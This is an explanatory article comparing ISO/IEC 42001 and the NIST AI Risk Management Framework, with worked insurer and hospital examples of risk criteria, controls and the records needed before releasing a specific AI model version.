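# ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the evidence required before an AI release

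## What is a management-system standard, and what is a release decision?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 under the title *Information technology*. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to much the same work. An organisation that follows either document assesses the risks of its AI systems, tests them and decides whether to put them into use. Both documents leave much of the detail of that decision to the organisation, in ISO/IEC 42001's case because it is a management-system standard.

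### Standards for organisations and standards for products

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a management system as the set of connected elements an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving those objectives. In practice, these elements include assigned responsibilities, written rules and records. A management-system standard lists what the system must include.

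The best-known example is ISO 9001, which covers quality. Global ACI (2026), an international body discussed below under accreditation, describes it as the world's most widely used quality-management standard, and has set a timetable for moving from the 2015 edition to the one that ISO (2026) launched on 16 September 2026. A bakery and a maker of brake pads can both work to ISO 9001, because its requirements aren't specific to any product. ISO/IEC 27001 is the equivalent for information security. It includes a list of 93 controls, which ISO sorts into organisational, people, physical and technological controls. A control is a measure that an organisation takes to modify a risk, such as a lock on the server-room door or a rule about who may open customers' files. ISO/IEC 42001 also has a list of controls. According to a note to its definition of the word, a control may not always have the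 effect that people intended or assumed.

A product standard, by contrast, might cap the temperature that a kettle's handle may reach. A laboratory boils water in the kettle, measures the handle's temperature and compares it with the limit. Anyone with the same model of kettle and a thermometer can repeat the test. ISO's *Conformity assessment* calls this testing, which means finding out one or more characteristics of an object or product. The kettle maker's ISO 9001 certificate concerns the company instead. It means that the company has set itself quality objectives, checks its own work and tries to eliminate the causes of faults. Where no law or product standard limits the handle's temperature, the company chooses its own limit. BSI, the British national standards body, says that management-system standards in general "don't tell you what your goals should be."

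ISO/IEC 42001 is like ISO 9001 in this respect. It requires an organisation to have criteria for telling acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, but leaves the organisation to write them. It sets no equivalent of the kettle's temperature limit, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers.

### Planning, doing, checking and improving

ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) requires committees that write or revise a management-system standard to follow a common structure, with identical clause numbers and titles and the same core definitions. A company that already runs an information-security management system will therefore quickly understand how the AI standard is organized. The shared clauses on planning (clause 6), operation (clause 8), performance evaluation (clause 9) and improvement (clause 10) form a cycle.

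For example, an insurer builds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their claims. At the planning stage, its staff notice that the assistant could wrongly tell a customer that a policy excludes flood damage. They decide how often they could tolerate this error and, as a control, have an employee read every unfavourable answer before it goes out. After running the assistant this way for some months, they count the errors, and an internal auditor checks whether employees actually read the answers. The auditor finds that on busy days they click through without reading. Management finds out why, changes the staffing or the software, and planning starts again with better information.

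Organisations largely set their own targets under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company that faithfully carries out a modest plan does well by that definition. The plan can't consider only the company's interests, because the risk assessment has to cover consequences for individuals and societies too, but the insurer still decides how many customers it may wrongly turn away.

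The cycle also fits awkwardly with a release decision. Continual improvement has no end date, and it works partly by correcting faults found in operation. Whoever decides to release does so on a particular day, with only what the organisation has learned so far. For some faults, a correction in the next round comes too late for the people already affected.

### "Shall" and "should"

How firmly a provision in a standard binds users depends on its verb. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, according to a drafting guide from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. KAN (2015), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, urged standards committees to choose these verbs carefully, because a careless choice creates unintended room for interpretation.

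ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Top management "shall establish an AI policy", so an organisation without one does not conform. The introduction states that organisations "should" consider AI-specific issues when they design their processes and information systems, but disregarding a recommendation is not in itself a failure to conform.

A "shall" clause can require that something exist without specifying how good it must be, though. "The organization shall establish and maintain AI risk criteria" makes having criteria mandatory but leaves the organization a wide choice about what they are. An auditor can easily make a case against an organization with no criteria, but has a much harder case against one with lenient criteria, because the sentence sets no level of strictness to judge them against. A product standard with a number in it gives the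 auditor or laboratory that level. Much of what follows about AI releases depends on this difference.

### Conformity, certification and accreditation

Conformity means fulfilling a requirement. An organisation can check its own conformity through an internal audit, and a customer can check it too. Only an audit by an independent third party can lead to a certificate, and only if the standard contains requirements, according to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* (MSS is short for management-system standard). The same page lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard with requirements, so an organisation can seek certification against it.

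Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes the standards but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Separate companies, known as certification bodies, do the auditing.

An accreditation body examines the certification body and attests to its competence, impartiality and consistency, as described in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020). In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits management-system certifiers using ISO/IEC 17021-1, as ANSI's *ISO management system standards* explains. Global ACI provides the international framework for accreditation, a role it took over from the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Accreditation is not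 compulsory, so two certificates for the same standard may differ in whether an accreditation body has examined the certifier. ISO advises buyers to check for accreditation but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

In the insurer's case, the accreditation body accredits the certification body, which certifies the insurer's management system. The auditors may well look at records about the AI assistant, but their certificate covers the system by which the insurer manages its AI work, including the assistant. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the assurance given by any such statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees."

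### Where release decisions fall in a system's life

Both documents treat an AI system as having a life cycle. NIST has published a comparison that matches the stages in its framework to those in ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on AI life-cycle processes, so one description of the stages will cover both.

The insurer first decides what the assistant is for and designs it. Its engineers gather data, such as past claims and policy wordings, and build the system, perhaps on top of another company's model. The insurer then checks that the assistant meets its specification (verification) and serves its intended use (validation). An assistant that quotes the policy accurately, but in language that customers misread, can pass verification and fail validation. After these checks, the insurer deploys the assistant, operates and monitors it, and eventually retires it.

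A release decision is a decision to put a particular version of an AI system into use or make it available. The first comes when the assistant goes live on the insurer's website, and others usually follow.

Six months later the engineers retrain the assistant on newer claims, or the supplier replaces the underlying model. Customers see the same name and chat window, but the behaviour may have changed, and the old test results describe a version that the insurer no longer runs. Letting the update go live is a separate release decision. Going back to an earlier version after a bad update is also a release decision, though people tend to think of it as just undoing a change.

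A new use calls for a release decision even if the software has not changed. Suppose the insurer lets the assistant, which previously only answered questions, settle small claims by itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine risks according to the intended use and the context of application, among other things, and here both have changed. A wrong answer can now leave a claimant unpaid rather than just confuse a customer.

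Internal access is the easiest kind of release to overlook, because nothing has gone public. Before launch, the insurer might give its own claims department the assistant, with the assistant permitted to open customer files and send email. This is a release under the definition above, though the developers may think of it as a trial, because staff are relying on the assistant for real work and it can already leak a file or send an incorrect email.

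These boundaries are less clear for AI systems that keep learning during use, which the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 singles out because their behaviour changes. If the assistant learned from every conversation, the version that the insurer approved in March would behave differently by June without anyone having decided to change it. The insurer would have to decide in advance how much the behaviour may change before the assistant counts as a new version.

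### The record for the exact version

Release-time evidence is the test results, assessments and approvals that exist for a specific version at the time of the release decision. Suppose the insurer plans to release version 3.2 of its assistant, and a colleague who did not build it has to review the plan the day before. She would want a record that unambiguously identifies version 3.2 and gives the dated results of running it on a sample of past claims, alongside the limit on wrongful refusals that the insurer set before seeing those results. She would also want the record to list the remaining faults, the name of the manager who accepted them and the reason.

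Several other documents she might receive are no substitute for test results on the version under review. A company policy that requires testing every version doesn't show that this one was tested. Excellent results for version 3.1 are evidence about that version, and she would need an argument for applying them to this one. If the engineers have scheduled a test for Thursday, she can't use its results in a decision on Tuesday.

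The ISO/IEC 42001 term "documented information" covers most of these papers. It includes documents about the management system, documents the organisation needs in order to operate, and records, which are evidence of results achieved. Most of what the reviewer wants is in the records. An organisation can have a great deal of documented information but few records for the version she is reviewing.

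### The two documents

A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence developed ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) call the world's first AI management system standard. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI, so it covers an insurer that uses a model as well as the company that supplied it. National bodies can adopt the text. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the international version. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and ISO notes that some industries are legally or contractually required to have some form of certification. An organisation can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its AI management system.

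NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023. The agency had developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the online introduction to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework groups its advice under four functions named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The OECD policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes it as voluntary and non-binding. It describes outcomes for organisations to work towards and imposes no requirements, so a certification body has nothing to certify against. Version 1.0 remains the finished text, but on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies have used for AI since that autumn.

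Even if a developer is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and uses the NIST framework, a customer or regulator may ask about version 3.2 on that Tuesday morning. What must a developer be able to show when it decides to release?

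## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an AI developer?

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. To conform, a developer must decide what its management system covers, write an AI policy, set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI systems against them, choose controls and keep records throughout. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition contains the full text. The European and UK edition has the same requirements and guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026).

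Clauses 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 share much of their wording with other management-system standards under the common structure of ISO/IEC (2021). Most of the AI-specific content is in clause 6, its counterpart clause 8, and two annexes of controls and guidance.

### Clauses 4 and 5: scope, policy and responsibility

Clause 4 requires a developer to determine the internal and external issues that affect its AI management system, including whether climate change is one of them. The developer must also consider what its AI systems are for and determine its role towards them. A company can hold several roles at once. The insurer with the claims assistant, for example, develops the assistant but may also be a customer of the company that supplies the underlying model. According to a note in the clause, these roles can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent.

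The developer then identifies the parties with an interest in its AI work, such as claimants and regulators, works out what they require and decides which of those requirements the management system will address. Finally, it documents the scope of the management system. If the system covers only part of a company, "organization" in the standard means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run that part. If the insurer leaves its claims division out of the scope, clauses 5 to 10 don't apply to the assistant.

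Clause 5 requires top management to provide resources, promote improvement and establish a written AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting AI objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. A one-page policy could satisfy this. Top management must also assign responsibilities for relevant roles, but the clause specifies only two responsibilities, which are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on its performance. The insurer decides for itself who may approve or stop a release.

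### Clause 6.1.1: risk criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and an effect as a positive or negative deviation from the expected. According to a note in the standard, people often express a risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood.

Clause 6.1.1 requires AI risk criteria that support four activities: telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assessing risks, treating them and assessing their impacts. A single cut-off figure would be unlikely to support all four, so the insurer would probably want a scale for how badly an error can hurt a customer, a second scale for how often it happens, and a rule for which combinations it will accept. The criteria needn't be numerical. A rule such as "The assistant may not reject a claim unless an employee agrees" also separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

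A note refers developers to two other standards for help in deciding how much risk to take, ISO/IEC 38507 on governance and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. ISO/IEC describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can customise to its context, so it doesn't set a limit on risk either. Another note leaves it to the organisation to "first adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context", perhaps by borrowing a definition from the sector where people will use the system.

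The clause doesn't expressly require the developer to write the criteria down, only to keep documented information on what it did to identify and address risks. But a developer that didn't write them down would struggle to show that it had applied them. The clause also lets a developer determine risks for groups of AI systems instead of one at a time. This saves work if the insurer runs a dozen similar chatbots, but a group assessment could miss a problem that only one of them has.

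### Clause 6.1.2: risk assessment

The developer must next define a risk assessment process that identifies risks, analyses their consequences and likelihood, determines a level for each, compares the levels with the criteria and prioritises the risks for treatment. The process has to analyse likelihood only "where applicable", so the assessment can include risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

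The design of the process must allow repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Clause 3, which contains the definitions, doesn't explain these words, so they presumably have their ordinary meanings:

- Results are consistent if two teams at the insurer, given the same facts about the assistant, arrive at roughly the same level of risk.
- They are valid if the level reflects the actual risk. A questionnaire that covers only data protection might yield the same answer every time and reveal nothing about wrongful refusals.
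- They are comparable if "high" means the same for the claims assistant as for the insurer's fraud detector, and the same this year as last.

The insurer could check for consistency by giving the same case to two teams that don't talk to each other. The clause doesn't require such a check, and none of the three qualities concerns strictness.

The developer's objectives also affect which risks the assessment finds, because the clause requires a process that identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". If the insurer's only objectives are to answer faster and at lower cost, its staff will tend to look for risks to speed and cost. The duty to consider consequences for individuals and societies counters this tendency, but it applies when staff analyse a risk they have already identified.

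Clause 6 doesn't name specific risks that a developer must consider. *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, a guide by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, gives security vulnerabilities and algorithmic bias as examples. Annex C of the standard lists eleven possible objectives, such as fairness and robustness, and seven sources of risk, such as poor training data, a high level of automation and immature technology. The annex is guidance rather than a requirement, and the developer decides which items are relevant.

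### Clause 6.1.3: risk treatment and the statement of applicability

Treatment means responding to a risk. The insurer might drop a feature, have an employee check the assistant's answers, or accept the errors. Clause 6.1.3 sets out steps for turning these options into controls, but it doesn't list the options.

The developer first selects its options for treating risk and determines every control it needs to carry them out. It then compares these controls with the reference list in Annex A to verify that it hasn't left out a necessary one. It considers the Annex A controls that are relevant to its options, identifies any others it needs, and considers the guidance in Annex B on how to implement them. A developer that starts by ticking off items in Annex A reverses this order and may have trouble explaining which risk each control is for.

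The developer then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Two possible grounds for exclusion given in the clause are that the control was not found necessary in the risk assessment, or that no law or other external rule requires it. A developer can exclude a control throughout the organisation or only for a specific AI system.

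The definition of the statement requires more than the clause does. According to a note in clause 3, the statement "shall" also reflect all the risks the developer has identified and the controls for each. A list of 38 controls marked only "yes" or "no" does not meet this requirement. Including the risks lets a reader look up a risk and see which controls the developer is relying on.

Finally, the developer draws up a risk treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and the residual risks. The developer must document the necessary controls, communicate them within the organisation and make them available to interested parties "as appropriate". The clause does not require the developer to publish its statement of applicability, so a customer may have to ask for it, and the developer may refuse.

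### Clause 6.1.4: impact assessment

The AI system impact assessment considers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies, whereas a risk assessment can include the insurer's own losses, such as fines or departing customers. The impact assessment covers deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and considers the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. For the claims assistant, misuse could mean a stranger getting it to reveal someone else's claim.

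The developer must document the result of the impact assessment and consider it in the risk assessment. Sharing it with interested parties is optional. If the impact assessment shows that elderly customers misunderstand the assistant more often than others do, the insurer has to consider this when it assesses the risk, but the clause doesn't specify how much weight to give the finding or whether it should delay a launch.

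Annex B recommends that the assessment consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or societies. It also recommends paying attention to the needs of children, elderly people, impaired people and workers. A separate document on impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), has clauses on timing, responsibilities and thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* describes such thresholds as a way to send certain uses to a higher level for review and approval. CMS also describes comprehensive documentation of the assessment as "required", but ISO/IEC presents ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance, and a developer can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it.

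Under clause 6.2, the developer must set AI objectives that are measurable "if practicable". For each objective, it must determine what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will evaluate the results. Under clause 6.3, which completes the planning stage, it must make any changes to the management system in a planned way.

### Clauses 7 to 10: running and checking the system

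Clause 7, on support, requires the developer to provide resources, determine what skills its AI work needs and keep evidence that its people have them. Those people must know the AI policy and the consequences of not conforming with the requirements. The developer must also decide what to communicate about the management system, when, how and to whom. Its documents need suitable identification, such as a title and date, and suitable review and approval. The clause mentions version control for documents but not for models.

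The developer designs its processes for assessing and treating risk under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8. It implements the controls it has chosen, monitors whether they work and considers corrective action if they don't. It also has to control outside products and services, which for the insurer would include the supplier's model. It performs risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes, and keeps all the results. If one assessment of the assistant goes badly and a second goes well, the insurer must keep the results of both.

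Clause 8 also requires the developer to verify that its risk treatment plan is effective, and to revise the plan where a treatment isn't working. For general operations, the developer needs enough records to give confidence that it carried out its processes as planned. The clause doesn't specify who must have that confidence, though the amount of records needed depends on it.

Clause 9 requires the developer to measure its own performance and to determine what to monitor, how and when. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the developer is free to decide exactly what to measure. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the management system meets both the standard's requirements and the developer's own, and the developer must choose objective and impartial auditors. Top management then reviews audit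 results, past nonconformities, monitoring data and changes in what interested parties need, and documents its decisions about improvements. The review covers the management system as a whole, so the insurer's directors could complete it properly without discussing any particular version of the assistant.

When the developer fails to meet a requirement, Clause 10 requires it to correct the nonconformity and deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar cases, and review whether its corrective action worked. It must keep evidence of each step. Suppose the insurer's own process requires a test before every update and an engineer skips one. Besides running the missing test, the insurer would have to investigate how the update was released without it and whether other updates had been too.

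### How binding are Annexes A and B?

A developer can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without implementing all 38 controls in Annex A or following all the guidance in Annex B, even though the standard's table of contents labels both annexes "normative". An organisation has to address a normative annex in order to conform, while an "informative" annex, the label given to Annexes C and D, is there to help.

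The controls in Annex A use the word "shall", but the annex's opening paragraph states that organisations need not use all of them and can design their own. Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to compare its controls with the Annex A list and justify its selection. An Annex A control becomes mandatory only once the developer has determined that it is necessary. Clause 8.1 then requires the developer to implement it, insofar as it relates to operating the management system.

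Excluding a control doesn't remove a duty that appears elsewhere in the standard. For example, an insurer could exclude control A.5.5, which covers assessing societal impacts, but it would still have to assess consequences for societies because clause 6.1.4 requires every conforming organisation to do so. Similarly, an organisation that excluded control A.2.2, which covers the AI policy, would still need one under clause 5.2.

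Annex B repeats the controls with "should" in place of "shall" and adds guidance on each. (Control B.7.6, on data preparation, still has "shall", probably through an editing slip.) Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to consider this guidance, but the developer can modify it or implement a control in its own way, and doesn't have to explain in the statement of applicability which guidance it left out. An auditor can reasonably ask whether the insurer looked at Annex B when choosing controls, but departing from the guidance after considering it is not in itself a nonconformity.

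*Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, says organisations should follow the guidance in Annex B where possible. That is sensible advice, but it is slightly stronger than what clause 6.1.3 says. Annex B contains most of the detail about testing and release, so an assessor who goes by the requirements alone has much less to work with than the standard's 51 pages at first suggest.

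### The nine groups of controls

The groups run from A.2 to A.10. Annex B reserves the number 1 for each group's objective, so the first control in each group ends in 2. The first control in group A.2, for example, is A.2.2.

| Group | Number of controls | What a developer does under them |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Documents an AI policy, determines where it meets other policies, such as those on privacy, and reviews it at planned intervals. |
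| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Allocates AI roles and sets up a process for reporting concerns. Annex B recommends protecting people who report from reprisals. |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computing resources and people behind an AI system. |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Establishes an impact assessment process, assesses effects on people and societies throughout the life cycle, and keeps the results for a defined period. |
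| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Sets objectives and processes for development, then documents each stage from requirements to event logs. |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Manages development data, records where data came from, sets quality requirements and documents how it prepares data. |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users, gives outsiders a way to report harm, plans how to communicate incidents and works out what it is obliged to report. |
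| A.9 Use | 3 | Sets processes and objectives for responsible use, and ensures that use matches the system's intended purpose. |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities with partners and suppliers, checks that suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI, and considers customers' needs. |

### The life-cycle controls

The nine controls in A.6 cover a system from its first objectives to its daily operation. They place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined, as the University of Edinburgh slides note.

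Under A.6.1.2, the developer documents its objectives for responsible development and builds in measures to achieve them. In Annex B's example, a developer whose objective is fairness should account for it in requirements, data collection, training and testing, and might require a particular tool for detecting unwanted bias.

Under A.6.1.3, the developer defines and documents its development process. The guidance lists eleven matters to consider in that process, including testing, human oversight, rules for training data, release criteria, sign-offs and change control. All eleven are recommendations, so a developer whose written process has no release criteria could still have implemented the control.

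A.6.2.2 calls for documented requirements for new AI systems and for "material enhancements" to existing ones. The standard's definitions don't cover that phrase, so when the insurer retrains its assistant on newer claims, it must judge whether the result is a material enhancement or routine maintenance. Annex B recommends recording why the developer is building the system, and revisiting the requirements if the system can't operate as intended.

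Under A.6.2.3, the developer documents the design and development of the AI system. Annex B lists the choice of learning algorithm, the training method, the hardware and software components, and how people interact with the system. It also includes security threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. The developer should produce a final description of the system's architecture, even if the design went through many rounds.

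A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, and A.6.2.5 covers deployment.

A.6.2.6 requires the developer to define what the system needs once it is running. "At the minimum", this "should" include monitoring, repairs, updates and support, so even the minimum is only a recommendation. The guidance here is more concrete than almost anywhere else in the standard. It warns that performance can change even when the model does not, because the incoming data change. It also suggests that the developer choose a metric, such as the F1 score, and set its own target value for the system. The F1 score is a single figure that falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses real cases. Annex B recommends checking how well the existing non-AI process performs, which for the insurer would mean finding out how often its human claims handlers make the same mistake.

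Under A.6.2.7, the developer determines what technical documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other audiences each need, and provides it. The documentation can include the system's purpose and limitations, test records and a plan for going back to an earlier version after a failure. According to the guidance, the documentation should be accurate and up to date, and the relevant managers should approve it.

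Under A.6.2.8, the developer decides at which stages to keep event logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. This minimum, unlike the one for operation and monitoring, is part of the "shall" requirement. A log can contain the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any output outside the intended range. The developer keeps the logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within its own retention policies and any legal rules.

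### One risk, from criterion to statement

Suppose the insurer assesses the risk that its assistant wrongly tells customers that their policy excludes certain damage. Some of them will believe the assistant and never claim. In a trial, claims handlers check 2,000 answers about coverage and find 12 such errors, or 0.6%. The insurer expects the assistant to give 40,000 answers about coverage a month, so it would misinform about 240 customers a month. The likely sources of the risk are outdated policy wordings in the data and the high level of automation. Annex C lists both kinds of source.

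The insurer's criterion for this kind of harm is that no more than 0.1% of coverage answers, or 40 a month, may wrongly deny cover. The risk is well above that limit, so it needs treatment. The insurer decides to have an employee read every unfavourable answer before it goes out. If this review catches nine in ten errors, 24 wrong denials a month will remain, or 0.06% of coverage answers, which is within the limit.

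The insurer now compares its plan with Annex A. None of the 38 controls mentions human oversight, which appears only in the guidance, so the employee's check goes into the statement as an additional control. The comparison also turns up controls that the insurer hadn't thought of, such as a way for customers to report a harmful answer. The part of the statement of applicability for this risk, which the insurer numbers R7, might look like this:

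| Control | Included? | Justification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional: human review of unfavourable answers | Yes | R7 exceeds the criterion without it. | An employee reads and can overrule each such answer. |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Yes | R7: the insurer needs an error rate before customers see the answers. | Staff test the assistant on past claims. |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Yes | R7: the error rate may rise as policies and questions change. | Claims handlers check 500 answers a week. |
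| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Yes | R7: after an error, staff must be able to find the customers affected. | The system stores each question and answer with the version number. |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Yes | R7: old policy wordings lead to wrong answers. | A named employee updates the wordings whenever a policy changes. |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | R7: customers will notice errors that the weekly sample misses. | Each refusal includes a link for challenging it. |
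| A.4.5 System and computing resources | No | No identified risk depends on the hardware, and no external rule requires the record. | None |

The last row is an example of an exclusion that someone could challenge. The guidance on A.4.5 mentions the location of computing resources. If the assistant runs in another country, the location may matter for customers' personal data, and the insurer might have to reconsider its justification for the exclusion.

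The weak point of the treatment is the assumption that employees catch nine in ten errors. If they click through on busy days and catch only two in three, 80 wrong refusals a month get past them, which is 0.2% of answers and twice the limit. The statement of applicability would look the same, so the insurer would discover the problem only by measuring how well the control works, as clause 8 requires.

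The criterion matters even more than the controls. If the insurer had set its limit at 1% instead of 0.1%, it would have accepted up to 400 wrong refusals a month, and the assistant would have met the criterion in its trial without any human review. The insurer would have had to consider the effect on customers in its impact assessment, but clause 6.1.1 would have allowed either limit.

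## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask of an AI developer?

The insurer could choose either limit on wrongful refusals under the NIST framework too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is its term for an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. If a law, industry rule or professional standard already covers the matter, the organisation should follow it. Otherwise, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself. The framework's core is a catalogue of 72 outcomes for finding, measuring and responding to risks.

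### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST sorts the outcomes into four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation and supports the other three, which a developer can carry out for a single AI system. Each function has categories with numbered subcategories, so Map 1.5 is the fifth outcome in the first category of Map.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What a developer does |
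|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Writes policies, assigns responsibilities, trains staff, keeps an inventory of AI systems and prepares for failures in suppliers' data or models. |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes what a system is for and where people will use it, sets a risk tolerance and works out whom the system could help or harm. |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system, tracks its risks over time and checks whether the metrics are any good. |
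| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, responds to the most important risks first, and plans for monitoring, incidents and shutdown. |

The subcategories describe outcomes. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It doesn't specify who sets the tolerances, by when, or how strict they must be. The ISO/IEC 42001 clause on risk criteria doesn't set a level of strictness either.

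Some subcategories give a reviewer more evidence to examine. Under Measure 1.1, a developer documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, which produces a list of gaps in its testing. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent assessors, or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Much of Measure concerns seven characteristics that NIST attributes to trustworthy AI systems. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' records for their doctors. The characteristics would raise questions like these:

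| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps working as required. | Do the summaries match the records? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | Could an error lead to a harmful prescription? |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users and copes with unexpected events. | Could an outsider use the tool to extract records? |
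| Accountable and transparent | People can get suitable information about the system, its outputs and the decisions behind it. | Can a doctor find out who approved this version? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context. | Can a doctor see which entry in the record a statement came from? |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data. | Does the tool read more of the record than it needs? |
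| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The developer deals with harmful bias and discrimination. | Are the summaries worse for patients who speak little English? |

In the NIST framework, validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a tool that gets records wrong isn't trustworthy however well it protects them. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. NIST also says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a developer can't make up for an unfair system by making it very secure.

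The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. If the company strips rare details from the records so that nobody can identify a patient, its tool may miss a rare disease. The company can test how much accuracy it loses, but according to NIST, tests can't settle how much loss is worth accepting. That depends on the values at stake, and the developer should make the choice openly and be able to justify it. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgment.

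### One risk through all four functions

Suppose the company built its tool on another firm's language model, and its staff worry about false summaries. A summary might say that a patient has no allergies when the record lists a penicillin allergy.

The company did its first work under Govern before this project existed. It requires the most thorough testing for any product doctors use in choosing a treatment (Govern 1.3), and its executives take responsibility for decisions about deployment risks (Govern 2.3). So before anyone has thought about allergies, the company has already decided how much testing they will require and who will be responsible for the result.

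Under Map, the team describes the setting. A doctor will read the summary just before an appointment, with the full record one click away. The team therefore decides to tolerate at most one summary in 1,000 with an error that could change the treatment. It records that the model performs poorly on scanned handwriting (Map 2.2) and defines how doctors will check the summaries (Map 3.5). It also estimates how often errors will occur and how much harm they could do, using incident reports and experience with similar products (Map 5.1). The company now knows enough to make what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision, and could drop the idea before building anything.

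It goes ahead, and under Measure the team tests for the risks identified under Map, starting with the most significant. Doctors who didn't build the tool compare 3,000 summaries with records like those in the hospitals that will use it. They find 12 dangerous errors, or four per 1,000, which is four times the tolerance. Ten of these come from the 600 records that contain handwriting. The other 2,400 records produce two errors, or 0.8 per 1,000, which seems to be within the tolerance.

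Two errors are too few to be sure, though, because the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about three per 1,000. NIST recommends reporting uncertainty along with test results, but it doesn't specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval has to be within the tolerance. To be cautious, the company has doctors check another 12,000 summaries of records without handwriting. They find four errors, and the interval now ends at about 0.9 per 1,000. The team also notes that it couldn't measure whether doctors will still check the summaries after a year of finding them correct.

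The results then go to the people responsible for Manage. According to NIST, they can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it (Manage 1.3). They avoid the handwriting problem by having the tool reject records that contain handwriting, and they consider accepting the remaining risk. At the error rate in the second test, a hospital group producing 30,000 summaries a month would get about ten dangerous errors in that time. The company documents this residual risk for the hospitals and for the doctors who use the tool (Manage 1.4).

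Under Manage 2.1, the company should also consider viable non-AI alternatives. Doctors who summarise records themselves make mistakes too, but the company can compare them with the AI system only if somebody has counted those mistakes. NIST lists establishing this human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. Under Manage 1.1, someone then has to use all this information to determine whether deployment should proceed.

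Suppose the company releases the tool, and a hospital starts using it in its emergency department, where doctors have no time to open the full record. Although the software hasn't changed, the setting no longer matches the one described under Map, and a tolerance of one in 1,000 may now be too high. If the hospital reports the change, the company can revise its description, set a new tolerance and test again. It might also add a rule under Govern that customers must ask before using the tool in a new department.

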